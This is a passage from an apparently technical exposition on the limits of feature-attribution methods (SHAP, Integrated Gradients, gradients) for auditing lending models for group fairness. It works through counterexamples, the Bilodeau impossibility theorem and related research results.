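Scores in group 0 now count positively and scores in group 1 negatively, and dividing by P(A = a) gives both groups equal weight whatever their sizes. They compute Shapley values for g and average them over everyone. The extra factor is the same for every set S of an applicant's features, so it just multiplies her ordinary SHAP values, and the average works out as

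E[φᵢ | A = 0] − E[φᵢ | A = 1]

With the marginal rule, this division is therefore the same as Lundberg's. Begley and colleagues also give versions for equalized odds and other group measures. They argue, correctly, that manipulating the explanation of a single feature cannot hide unfairness from their method, because the shares must still sum to the gap. But the protection comes from the total, which the auditor could have computed from the predictions.

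A more recent paper claims a closer connection. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, treat the groups as the players instead of the features, and prove that a classifier satisfies a group fairness criterion exactly when the groups' Shapley values are equal. For demographic parity, let r₀ and r₁ be the two groups' acceptance rates, r the overall rate, and c the rate of a random classifier. The game is worth 0 with no groups, r₀/c or r₁/c with one group, and r/c with both. The Shapley formula gives

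φ(group 0) = ½ × r₀/c + ½ × (r − r₁)/c

φ(group 1) = ½ × r₁/c + ½ × (r − r₀)/c

φ(group 0) − φ(group 1) = (r₀ − r₁)/c

The theorem is true, but the difference between the Shapley values is just the ordinary gap divided by a constant. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues themselves describe the significance test they derive from it as a standard two-sample proportion test. The equivalence concerns a different game from the one behind feature attributions, and the inputs to that game are the rates an auditor would calculate, so it doesn't show that feature attributions can certify fairness.

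They then divide the difference among features. They trained a classifier on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and compared how often it correctly identified the men and women who do. The men's Shapley value was 1.047 and the women's 0.565. With c set to 0.5, the difference of 0.482 is a gap of about 24 percentage points. Age contributed 0.430 to the difference, weekly hours 0.281 and education 0.067, while marital status contributed −0.296, which narrowed the gap. The predictions determine the total difference, but each feature's share also depends on the rule used to divide it. Under the equal surplus value, a faster rule that also satisfies completeness and symmetry, age contributed 0.817 and education −0.152.

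The result also depends on which gap is measured and in which model. Begley and colleagues analysed the same census data and found that marital status contributed heavily to widening the gap between men and women. The two results are compatible because they concern different gaps in different models, but someone who wanted to know whether using marital status hurts women would get opposite answers from them.

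### Gaps that cancel

Since only the sum of the attribution gaps is tied to the scores, large gaps can cancel. Consider the score

0.5 + 0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂

where x₁ measures income and x₂ the length of an applicant's credit history, on suitable scales. The average values of (x₁, x₂) are (1, −1) in group 0 and (0, 1) in group 1. For a linear model, the interventional SHAP share of a feature is its weight times its distance from the baseline average, so the attribution gaps are

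income: 0.2 × (1 − 0) = +0.2

credit history: 0.1 × (−1 − 1) = −0.2

Both groups have an average score of 0.6. If applicants vary around their group's averages in the same way in both groups, the two score distributions are also the same, and the lender accepts the same share of each group at any cut-off. An auditor who required a zero attribution gap for every feature would fail a lender that satisfies demographic parity.

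She cannot tell from attribution gaps alone whether failing the model would be wrong, because cancelling gaps can arise for different reasons. This lender awards the same points for the same income and credit history, whoever the applicant is. The gap of 0.2 for income is the model's weight multiplied by a difference between the groups, so it reflects the applicants as much as the model. In the SHAP tutorial, by contrast, the cancelling gaps come from faulty records and do harm individuals. Begley and colleagues produced cancelling gaps on purpose by correcting an unfair model with a training method that penalises disparity. In the corrected model, the effects of sex and relationship almost perfectly offset those of marital status and the other features.

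Amri-Jouidel and colleagues can link fairness to individual features only under a much stronger assumption. They prove that each feature contributes equally to both groups within every subset of the features if and only if the classifier meets the fairness criterion on every subset. The lender above fails this condition because a model restricted to income alone would favour group 0.

### Equal attributions, unequal decisions

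The opposite failure is more serious for certification. Let the score be x₁ + x₂, where each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability in both groups. In group 0 the two features are always equal. In group 1 they are always opposite. With both groups, equally large, as the baseline, each feature's share is simply its value:

φ₁ = x₁ and φ₂ = x₂

Each share is therefore +1 for half of each group and −1 for the other half, so the groups do not differ in the average or the full distribution of any single share. Conditional SHAP gives the same result, because x₁ and x₂ are independent in the combined population.

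| | Shares (φ₁, φ₂), each pair equally common | Scores | Accepted at a cut-off of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | 2 and −2 | half |
| Group 1 | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | 0 and 0 | none |

The average score is zero in both groups, so the group-sum identity holds and gives a gap of zero, but the lender accepts half of group 0 and nobody in group 1.

Part of the problem is that the attributions explain the score, but the decision causes the harm. If the auditor applies SHAP to the decision itself (1 for acceptance, 0 for refusal), each feature has an attribution gap of ¼, and the two gaps sum to the true acceptance gap of ½.

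Both examples illustrate a lemma about Lundberg's method that Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) prove in *Beyond Demographic Parity*. The score can be independent of group even when some attributions are not, and it can depend on group even when each attribution, taken alone, is independent of group. Checking features one at a time therefore cannot establish or rule out demographic parity.

### Comparing all the attributions together

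In the second example, only the combination of the two shares distinguishes the groups. Mougan and colleagues accordingly propose a stricter requirement, which they call equal treatment: the joint distribution of all the attributions must be the same in both groups,

(φ₁, …, φₙ) independent of A

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* contrasts this with Lundberg's division, which compares only averages. Equal treatment implies demographic parity. The score is the baseline average plus the sum of the shares, so if the shares have the same joint distribution in both groups, the scores also have the same distribution, and acceptance rates are equal at every cut-off. Demographic parity does not imply equal treatment, as the example of the lender with cancelling gaps shows.

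Equal treatment has a practical advantage over some other definitions of fairness because it needs only the model, people's features and their group labels. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compares the definitions for a university that selects applicants. Equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates among qualified applicants, needs data on who was qualified, and causal definitions need background knowledge that is rarely available.

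Mougan and colleagues test a model for equal treatment by computing its attributions for many people and training a second model, the inspector, to predict each person's group from them. They then measure the inspector's AUC on fresh data, which is the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, with ties counting as half. If the attributions are independent of group, every inspector has an AUC of exactly ½. An AUC significantly different from ½ is therefore evidence of unequal treatment in this sense.

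In simulations, Mougan and colleagues made one feature increasingly correlated with group. When the outcome depended on that feature, and the trained model therefore used it, the inspector's AUC rose with the correlation. Otherwise, the AUC stayed near ½, while an inspector based on the raw features raised a false alarm. Attributions have this advantage over raw features because they filter out group differences that do not affect the model. On US census data, the inspector distinguished racial groups better from attributions than from predictions alone, and it identified education as a strong proxy.

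Still, the test gives weaker assurance than the definition. Like Wang and colleagues' metric, it does not limit how often a model that violates the requirement will pass.

The result depends heavily on the choice of inspector. The main experiments use logistic regression, which ranks people by a weighted sum w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂. In the example with equal and opposite features, this sum is ±(w₁ + w₂) in group 0 and ±(w₁ − w₂) in group 1, with each sign equally common. Both distributions are symmetric around zero, so the AUC is exactly ½ for every choice of weights. An inspector that could multiply the two shares would be right every time, since φ₁φ₂ is 1 in group 0 and −1 in group 1. The counterexample that Mougan and colleagues use to prove half of their lemma has the same structure, so the inspector in their main experiments would also fail to separate the groups there. More flexible inspectors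 help, but an AUC of ½ still shows only that the inspector used did not separate the groups.

The test also departs from the theorem in a smaller way. The proof that equal treatment implies demographic parity needs every feature's share, but the inspector's inputs omit the protected attribute's share. If a lender scored everyone in group 0 at 0.6 and everyone in group 1 at 0.4, every other feature's interventional share would be zero, and the inspector could not detect the difference. The test suits models that do not take the protected attribute as an input.

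The more fundamental question is whether equal treatment, perfectly measured, means what its name suggests. Mougan and colleagues present it as a condition on how a model reaches its predictions, and not just on the predictions. But consider a lender whose score is x in group 0 and −x in group 1, where x is +1 for a high income and −1 for a low one, and both are equally common in each group. It accepts high earners from group 0 and low earners from group 1. Against the whole population,

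v(∅) = v({x}) = v({A}) = 0, v({x, A}) = f

φ(income) = φ(group) = f/2

Half of each group has the shares (½, ½) and the other half has (−½, −½). The joint distribution of shares is the same in both groups, so this lender achieves equal treatment exactly, even with the share of group included. A perfect inspector with unlimited data would therefore pass it, although it rewards in one group what it penalises in the other.

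The requirement can also wrongly reject a model. If one group earns more than the other and a model counts everyone's income in the same way, the distributions of income's share will differ, and the model will violate equal treatment. Both errors arise because the definition compares whole groups instead of similar people. Popoola and Sheppard's version of procedural fairness, which compares explanations among people with the same task-relevant features, would fail the lender who reverses the effect of income and pass the one who applies a single rule. But it requires someone to decide which features are relevant to the task, which attributions cannot determine.

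### Zero for the protected attribute

Deciding which features are relevant matters most for proxies. Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024) note in *On Explaining Unfairness* that, for example, zip codes can stand in for race, personality tests for disability, and keywords in a résumé for gender. A model that discriminates only through such features need not use the protected attribute. If it doesn't, the dummy axiom requires interventional SHAP to give that attribute a share of zero.

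This is what happens with the lender who approves the west of the city and refuses the east. The overall approval rate is 50%, so district receives +0.5 for every applicant in the west and −0.5 for every applicant in the east. Since 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 live in the west,

average share of district in group 0 = 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.3

average share of district in group 1 = 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.3

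The attribution gap is correctly calculated as 0.6 for district and zero for group. An auditor who looks only at the attribution to group sees no gap, even though the lender's approval rates differ by 60 percentage points between groups. If she looks at every feature, she learns that the whole gap is attributed to district, but not whether district predicts repayment or is only a proxy for group.

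*Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) offers another way to look for proxies when an auditor cannot rerun the model on changed inputs. It measures how much information about the protected attribute is present in both a feature and the decision. This is also a statistical dependency, so it does not show whether using the feature is justified.

Mougan and colleagues prove that if a model is linear and its features, including the protected attribute, are all independent of one another, the attribute's shares are all zero exactly when the model satisfies demographic parity and equal treatment, which are equivalent in this case. But independent features cannot be proxies for one another, so the theorem does not cover models that use proxies for the protected attribute.

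Conditional SHAP does not reliably expose proxies either, although it did give group a non-zero share in the east–west example. Mougan and colleagues give a counterexample, retold here as a loan decision. The score is a single permitted feature, x₁, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1 in group 0, and equally likely to be +2 or −2 in group 1. Interventional SHAP gives group a share of zero because the model does not use group. Conditional SHAP also gives group a share of zero, because learning an applicant's group leaves her expected score at zero. But at a cut-off of 1.5, the lender accepts half of group 1 and none of group 0.

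Trained models show the same pattern. Begley and colleagues took a model that predicted high incomes from census data and retrained it to suppress the influence of sex. Sex's share of the attribution fell to zero, while the shares of marital status and relationship rose. The retrained model made the same prediction as the original for more than 98% of people in the test data, and the demographic parity gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184.

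## Why can an attribution fail to show whether a model uses a feature?

Group lowered one high earner's score but received a share of zero, because her penalty cancelled out in the average. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general theorem about every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024. No test based on such a method's attributions for one case is guaranteed to do better than a biased coin at detecting how the model behaves near that case.

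### A test that sees one explanation

Bilodeau and colleagues argue that "understanding" a model is not well defined until someone names a task, and they consider two. In the recourse task, a person wants to know whether raising a feature, such as income, would raise or lower the model's output. In the spurious-features task, the person wants to know whether the model responds to a feature at all, for example whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. Both tasks concern what the model would do if one feature changed and the others stayed the same.

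The auditor wants to know how the score for applicant x varies as feature j moves between xⱼ − r and xⱼ + r, where xⱼ is the applicant's value of feature j and r is the size of the changes that matter. Her null hypothesis, H₀, is that the score stays constant over this interval. Her alternative hypothesis, H₁, is that it varies by at least some stated amount.

A test h takes the full list of attributions for this applicant, Φ(f), and returns the probability with which the auditor should reject the null hypothesis. The test may be a simple threshold or something much more elaborate. Its quality depends on its worst performance under each hypothesis:

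specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h(Φ(f)) over all models f in H₀

sensitivity = the lowest value of h(Φ(f)) over all models f in H₁

So specificity is the guaranteed probability of accepting a true null hypothesis, and sensitivity is the guaranteed probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. A perfect test has 1 for both. A coin that rejects with probability q, whatever the model, has a specificity of 1 − q and a sensitivity of q. These sum to one for every q, and this is what random guessing means here. The theorem states that, under two assumptions about the baseline and the class of models, every test based on complete and linear attributions satisfies

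specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

### Four models and one applicant

The reason is easiest to see with a single feature. Suppose the lender records where in the city each applicant lives as a number t, from −1 at the eastern edge to +1 at the western edge, so location is now a continuous proxy. One applicant lives in the middle, at t = 0, and the auditor wants to know whether her score would change if she lived up to 0.2 further east or west. The baseline consists of two reference applicants, one at each edge, weighted equally.

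If the model uses only location, linearity gives the other features a share of zero, and completeness leaves one possible value for the share of location:

φ = f(0) − ½[ f(−1) + f(1) ]

SHAP, Integrated Gradients and every other complete and linear method give this same number. It depends on the score at three points, two of which are as far from the applicant as possible within the city. The table gives the scores of four models, which are linear between the listed points.

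| Model | t = −1 | t = −0.2 | t = 0 | t = 0.2 | t = 1 | Share of location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep near her, 0.5 at the edges | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Steep near her, 0 at the edges | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Flat near her, 0 at the edges | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The model in the top row has a slope of 2 near the applicant, so her score would go from 0.1 to 0.9 as she moved across the interval. Its attribution for location is zero because the score returns to 0.5 at both baseline points. The model in the bottom row does not respond to location anywhere near her, but location gets an attribution of 0.5, which is her entire score.

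An auditor might take a zero share to mean that location makes no difference to the applicant, and a large share to mean that it does. The first reading is wrong about the top row, and the second is wrong about the bottom row. Reversing the readings doesn't help, because each attribution also belongs to a model for which the usual reading is right. Knowing the applicant's score doesn't help either, because it is 0.5 in all four models.

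Let q be the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when the share is zero. The constant model satisfies the null hypothesis, so the test's specificity is at most 1 − q. The steep model in the top row satisfies the alternative, so the test's sensitivity is at most q. Sensitivity and specificity therefore sum to at most one for any test.

The attribution fails at the recourse task in the same way. Reflecting the top model from east to west makes the score fall where it used to rise, but the share is still zero. An applicant therefore cannot tell from the attribution which direction to move.

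The problem also occurs without the sharp corners in these models. The smooth score 0.5 + 0.4 sin(πt) equals 0.5 at the applicant's location and at both edges, so location again gets a share of zero, even though the score rises from about 0.26 to about 0.74 across the interval.

### What the theorem assumes

The assumption about the baseline is that it puts some probability on values of feature j outside the interval around the case. This is a mild condition. A baseline drawn from all applicants satisfies it unless nearly everyone resembles the applicant in that feature, and a single reference applicant satisfies it if she lives far enough away. If the only reference applicant lived at t = 0.2, inside the interval, the top model would give location a share of 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, and the auditor would see that the model responds to it. (A model could still vary inside the interval and return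 to the same score at 0.2, so a zero share would remain inconclusive.)

The assumption about the models is that their class is rich enough to include, for any model, others that behave the same way inside the interval and continue outside it in straight pieces with different slopes. Bilodeau and colleagues note that neural networks built from rectified linear units satisfy this. Such a unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged, so each one adds a bend to an otherwise straight line, and a few are enough to build any model in the table.

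Linear regression doesn't satisfy the assumption, because a line has the same slope near the applicant as everywhere else. For a linear model, interventional SHAP multiplies a feature's weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline average. An auditor can therefore recover the weight from one attribution unless that difference is zero, as it is for the applicant in the middle of the city.

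### The proof, step by step

The general proof extends what happened in the table to any interval, any baseline that meets the assumption, and any number of features.

**Reduce the problem to one feature.** In a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, f(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(xᵢ), linearity and completeness together fix the share of feature j:

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[ fⱼ(Xⱼ) ]

where Xⱼ is the value of feature j for a random draw from the baseline. Shapley's axioms already gave this result for interventional SHAP. For Integrated Gradients it follows from calculus, because the slope of the sum with respect to feature j is just the slope of fⱼ, and integrating that slope along the path from a baseline point x′ gives fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x′ⱼ). Averaging over the baseline gives the formula.

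Let g be a function of feature j that can behave in any way within the interval around the applicant, whether rising, falling or staying flat. Outside the interval, g can continue in any convenient way.

**Adjust the model where the auditor isn't looking.** Let b(t) be the distance from t to the interval, so that b is zero inside the interval and grows in a straight line on either side. For any number c, the function g + c·b agrees with g throughout the interval, but its attribution is

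φⱼ = g(xⱼ) − E[ g(Xⱼ) ] − c × E[ b(Xⱼ) ]

The baseline puts some probability outside the interval, so E[b(Xⱼ)] is greater than zero. To obtain a chosen attribution φ*, it is enough to set

c = ( g(xⱼ) − E[ g(Xⱼ) ] − φ* ) / E[ b(Xⱼ) ]

For example, we can change the constant model to give an attribution of 0.5. Both baseline points are 0.8 away from the interval, so c = (0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5)/0.8 = −0.625. The new score falls by 0.625 per unit outside the interval and reaches zero at the baseline points, which gives the bottom row of the table.

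**Two different models can have the same explanation.** Suppose one function, g₀, satisfies the null hypothesis and another, g₁, satisfies the alternative. We can choose c separately for each so that feature j gets the same share in both models, and keep all the other one-feature functions the same. The two models then have identical attributions, so any test based on the attributions rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability q for both. Its specificity is therefore at most 1 − q and its sensitivity at most q.

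Bilodeau and colleagues describe the result as a complete lack of connection between attributions and local behaviour, meaning that neither can be inferred from the other. A credit score must lie between 0 and 1, which limits the values c can take, so not every attribution can go with every local behaviour. The last step still works because it needs only one attribution that both hypotheses share, and every model in the table stays between 0 and 1. The models are also no more complicated than the ones a test gets right, so an auditor can't dismiss them as exotic.

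The theorem limits what a test can guarantee in the worst case. A test can do badly in that case and still do well on the models people usually train, so the theorem does not imply that a test gets half of all real models wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues also examined average performance and trained networks, where a test's performance depends on which models occur in practice.

### Completeness and linearity are compatible

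The theorem proves that one attribution from a complete and linear method cannot guarantee an answer to a certain kind of question. It does not rule out such methods. Interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear, and if no method were, the theorem would be true but would apply to nothing.

Some similar axioms do conflict. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that completeness becomes contradictory if one drops the baseline and requires the shares to add up to the score itself. A lender who gives everyone a score of 0.5 uses no features, so every share should be zero, but the shares would also have to sum to 0.5. The paper also proves that completeness, linearity and the requirement that unused features get zero become incompatible once one adds a further axiom, "strong symmetry".

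A third result in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* is closer to the auditor's problem: completeness conflicts with a local version of the dummy axiom, which would give a feature zero whenever the model ignores it near the case. The bottom model in the table ignores location near the applicant, so the local axiom would require location's share to be zero, but completeness requires the shares to account for the difference of 0.5 between her score and the baseline's. A method that explains how an applicant differs from a distant baseline therefore cannot also reliably describe what happens when her features change slightly.

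### Why the gradient does better, and how much better

The plain gradient does not satisfy completeness, and changing the model at the edges of the city does not affect it. In the table, it is 2 for both steep models and 0 for both flat ones, a distinction missed by SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the more sophisticated methods designed to improve on it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that tests based on the gradient can succeed when the changes are small enough.

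A positive slope at the applicant's location means the score rises over a small enough distance, but how small depends on the model, and the auditor can't work it out from the slope. Suppose she fixes the distance at 0.2 before seeing the model. A lender's score could be flat between −0.05 and 0.05, then climb to 0.9 at 0.2 and drop to 0.1 at −0.2. Its gradient at 0 is zero, just as it is for a constant score, so the gradient can't distinguish the two either.

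Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, make this qualification precise. They represent what the recipient knows in advance about the model as a class of possible models. The score narrows the class to models that give this applicant this score, and the explanation may narrow it further. They call the explanation informative if there is a positive probability of drawing a random sample of other people for whom the remaining models can produce fewer combinations of predictions than the score alone allowed. This is a very low bar, since the explanation only has to rule something out.

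Gradients fail to clear it for the class of all differentiable models, and also if one limits how steep a model may be. The proof changes the model inside a tiny ball around the applicant. This gives it any permitted slope at that point, and the predictions for everyone in a finite sample stay as they were, because none of them falls inside the ball. Gradients become informative once there is also a limit on how quickly the slope can change. If the slope changes by at most β per unit of distance, then a move of size s satisfies

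| f(x + s) − f(x) − f′(x)·s | ≤ βs²/2

If the slope is zero at the applicant's location and β = 1, the score can change by at most 0.02 over a distance of 0.2. For the score to change by 0.4 over the same distance, as it does in the counterexample, β would have to be at least 20. The gradient therefore gives an auditor a guarantee only if the auditor knows β from another source.

Knowing β helps much less with SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The slope of 0.5 + 0.4 sin(πt) changes by at most about 4 per unit, which is modest, but location still gets a share of zero. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, reach a similar conclusion by constructing models whose output cannot jump or change faster than a fixed rate, and others that are differentiable any number of times. In each, SHAP gives a share of zero to the only feature that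 can change the prediction and a non-zero share to the other.

### From the theorem to discrimination

Bilodeau and colleagues do not apply their theorem to discrimination between groups, but the application takes only a few lines. Age is a protected attribute in many settings, and it has many values. Take an applicant aged 40, and suppose that the auditor will pass a model if its score for this applicant doesn't change between the ages of 35 and 45, and fail it if the score changes by 0.2 or more. To certify the model, she needs at most a small probability δ of passing any model of the second kind. Failing a model means rejecting the null hypothesis, so her test must have a sensitivity of at least 1 − δ. By the theorem,

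specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity ≤ δ

If an auditor allows a 5% chance of passing a discriminatory model, she can guarantee at most a 5% chance of passing a model that ignores age. An audit this strict would be useless to a lender whose model ignores age. The construction also works when age is recorded in whole years, since it needs only some ages inside the interval and some baseline applicants with ages outside it.

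The same reasoning covers continuous proxies. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model in the top row of the table approves everyone in the western half of the city and, apart from the very edge, nobody in the eastern half. This is the earlier lender's model, which approved 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1. The attribution for the applicant in the middle gives location a share of zero, although she would have been refused the loan if she lived a little further east.

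The theorem limits only what the auditor can learn from the explanation. She can still find the 60-point gap in approvals by counting decisions.

### A protected attribute with two values

The theorem does not cover a protected attribute with only two values, such as the applicant's group membership. If the interval around the applicant includes both values, no values are left outside it for the baseline. If the interval includes only her own value, the attribute cannot change within it, so there is no change to detect.

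For a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, a two-valued attribute in fact causes no difficulty. The formula for the share of A becomes

φ(A) = (proportion of the baseline in the other group) × (effect of her group compared with the other)

This is zero only if the model ignores A or the baseline contains nobody from the other group. A zero share can mislead only if the effect of A depends on another feature.

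That is common enough. Write A = +1 and A = −1 for the two groups, and let B be +1 for a permanent job and −1 for a temporary one. All four combinations are equally common, so A and B are independent, and the baseline is the whole population. The lender's scores are

f(1, 1) = 0.6, f(1, −1) = 0.2, f(−1, 1) = 0.4, f(−1, −1) = 0.8

with A written first. Consider an applicant with A = 1 and B = 1. The average score is v(∅) = 0.5. People in her group average v({A}) = 0.4, people with permanent jobs average v({B}) = 0.5, and her own score is v({A, B}) = 0.6. So

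φ(A) = ½(0.4 − 0.5) + ½(0.6 − 0.5) = 0

φ(B) = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(0.6 − 0.4) = 0.1

Group gets a share of zero, but switching her group would lower her score from 0.6 to 0.4. The same calculation for all four types gives the following.

| A | B | Score | Share of group | Share of job | Score if group is switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | +0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
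| −1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0.2 |

The applicant in the third row suffers most from this. With a cut-off of 0.5, the lender refuses her but would have approved her if she had belonged to the other group. Yet in her explanation, group makes no contribution and her permanent job counts against her.

One can see where the zero comes from by writing the scores as a formula:

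f = 0.5 − 0.1A + 0.2AB

SHAP gives group all of the term −0.1A but splits the interaction 0.2AB evenly between the two features. Group's share is therefore −0.1A + 0.1AB, which is zero for everyone with a permanent job. But when the lender switches someone's group, the whole interaction changes sign, not just half, so the two terms no longer cancel. Conditional SHAP gives the same shares because A and B are independent. Integrated Gradients does too, if the formula also defines the score for values between −1 and 1.

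Suppose another lender ignores group and uses the score 0.5 + 0.1B. The applicant in the first row gets the same score of 0.6, with the same shares of 0 for group and 0.1 for job, and the average score is also the same. Any test based on this explanation must treat the two lenders the same way, so by the coin-flipping argument its specificity and sensitivity can't sum to more than one. This extends the conclusion to two-valued attributes, but only for classes of models that allow interactions.

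Létoffé and colleagues published an even starker example with two yes-or-no features. On the scale of a credit score, it can be written as

f(0, 0) = 0.1, f(0, 1) = 0.9, f(1, 0) = 0.7, f(1, 1) = 0.7

For an applicant with (1, 1), changing the second feature alone leaves the score at 0.7, while changing the first alone raises it to 0.9. Yet SHAP gives the first feature zero and the second 0.1. If the first feature is group membership, SHAP gives no credit to the characteristic that lowers her score and some credit to one she could change without affecting it. This also happens in models with more features. Létoffé and colleagues prove that, for every odd number of features from three upwards, there is a yes-or-no classifier for which SHAP gives zero to a feature that matters for the prediction.

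### One explanation or all of them

The theorem's result is limited because the auditor has so far seen the explanation for only one applicant. A second explanation, for a well-chosen applicant, is enough to tell these two lenders apart. In the job table, for the applicant with A = 1 and B = −1, group's share is −0.2 for the lender who uses group and zero for the lender with the score 0.5 + 0.1B.

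At the other extreme, suppose that the auditor has complete attributions for every possible input, all computed with the same baseline. Write b for the average score on the baseline. Completeness can then be rearranged as

f(x) = b + Σᵢ φᵢ(x)

She knows the whole model except for the constant b, and b cancels when she compares two people. For permanent employees in the two groups,

f(1, 1) − f(−1, 1) = (0 + 0.1) − (0 − 0.1) = 0.2

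This is the exact effect of switching group, recovered from two explanations in which group's share is zero. The effect appears in job's share, which is +0.1 in one group and −0.1 in the other for people with the same job. But if she can get an explanation for every input, she can usually get the scores too and subtract them directly. She would also need a lot of explanations, since 20 yes-or-no features already give more than a million inputs.

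With two features, group (A) and job (B), each taking values ±1, SHAP gives group zero attribution for every applicant only if the model doesn't use group. Any such model can be written as f = m + uA + wB + zAB, and group's share under SHAP is (u + zB/2)A. This share can be zero for permanent employees or for temporary ones, but it is zero for both only if u and z are both zero. Completeness and linearity alone don't guarantee this property. A method that adds features in a fixed order, starting with group, is also complete and linear, but it assigns the whole interaction to job. For the score 0.5 + 0.2AB, it gives group zero for every applicant, although switching group changes every score by 0.4.

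Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, prove the general version for interventional SHAP. A feature has a share of zero at every point of the "extended support" if and only if the model doesn't depend on it there. The extended support contains every combination of the values that the features take individually, including combinations that no real person has. A share of zero at the real data points alone isn't enough. They construct a model for data that lie on a ring, in which one feature has a share of exactly zero at every real data point, yet the model's output on the ring clearly depends on that feature.

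The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data independently before computing the shares, which produces artificial people from the extended support. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also show a bound for shares that are small but not zero. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, there are d features, and a feature's average absolute share over these artificial people is at most ε. Then some model that ignores the feature has a mean squared difference from the original of less than d²ε.

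The guarantee holds, but it is weak. With ten features, an average share as small as 0.001 allows a mean squared difference of up to 0.1, or a typical difference of about 0.3 in the score. To guarantee a typical difference of at most 0.05, the average share would have to be no more than 0.000025. The bound also applies only to an average over artificial people, so it permits much larger differences for a small number of real ones.

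In practice, an auditor has explanations for some people, such as a few thousand applicants, but not for everyone. Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations can still be uninformative. If features have continuous values and the model may be a decision tree of any depth, even a million interventional SHAP explanations rule out no combination of predictions for new people. The same is true if the model is a sum of one-feature trees, even though SHAP then exactly recovers each feature's contribution relative to its average.

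An applicant's SHAP values depend on the model only through its average score and its scores for inputs that share at least one feature value with hers. A deep enough tree can put any finite number of other people into boxes small enough to avoid all such inputs, and give those people any scores. A tree of limited depth can make only so many boxes, and the explanations become informative once it runs out. As with the gradient, the auditor must know the limit, which the explanation does not provide.

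These results are compatible with those of Bhattacharjee and colleagues because a difference confined to tiny boxes barely changes an average. Günther and colleagues ask what an auditor can rule out with certainty, and they leave open what she could rule out with high probability after seeing many explanations.

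## Do attributions mislead in models trained in the ordinary way?

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns the worst case, so attributions may be more reliable in models trained in the ordinary way. Lenders rarely choose a model to defeat an auditor, and ordinary training may produce simpler functions than the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues concede that their theory does not rule this out, but they also calculate average performance and report experiments on trained networks, where SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Other researchers have tested attributions on models with known disparities between groups. Their results are more favourable to attributions for finding biased predictions, but not for telling which model is fair.

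### How often the sign is wrong

The calculation uses models with a single feature,

f(x) = axⁿ − x

where n is a fixed whole number of at least 2 and a is a random draw from the standard normal distribution. The class is too simple for the theorem to apply. For a person with x = 1, Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether the attribution has the same sign as the slope. They state that the signs disagree for between a quarter and a half of the models, for every complete and linear method, if the average of xⁿ on the baseline lies between ½ and 1.

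Take n = 2 and a baseline of two equally weighted people, at −0.8 and 0.8. The average of x² is then 0.64, and completeness gives

φ = (a − 1) − 0.64a = 0.36a − 1

The slope at x = 1 is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. The attribution is positive only when a is above 2.78. In about 31% of draws, a falls between these values, so the score rises with x but the attribution is negative. An auditor who always answered "the score falls" would also be wrong about 31% of the time, so the attribution adds almost nothing in this example.

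The bound needs a condition that the proposition doesn't list. A single reference person at 0.8 satisfies the stated condition, but the signs then disagree for only about 2% of models. She is close to the person being explained, so the difference between their scores mostly reflects the slope. The bound of a quarter to a half holds if the baseline values average zero, as they do in the two-person example.

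Nobody trains a model by drawing a coefficient from a normal distribution, however, so this calculation cannot show how often attributions mislead in practice.

### Eighty trained networks

In experiments released in 2022, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five were tables on credit approval, the origin of wines, chess positions, proteins and the age of abalone, and three were collections of small images. The networks were ordinary and mostly accurate. Those for credit approval were right 80% of the time, and those for handwritten digits 99%.

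For each network, they computed attributions for 20 test cases using SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of a case. They then found the correct answers by running the network on 20 copies of each case. Across the copies, one feature moved in even steps from 10% of its full range below its original value to 10% above, while everything else stayed the same.

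In the recourse task, the correct answer was "raise the feature" if the network's average output was higher on the upper half of the band than on the lower half. The test gave that answer if the attribution exceeded a threshold. In the spurious-features task, the network counted as sensitive to a feature if its output varied more across the band than in 80% of comparison cases. The test for this task used only the size of the attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues plotted each method's true positive rate against its false positive rate, using 40 thresholds for each task.

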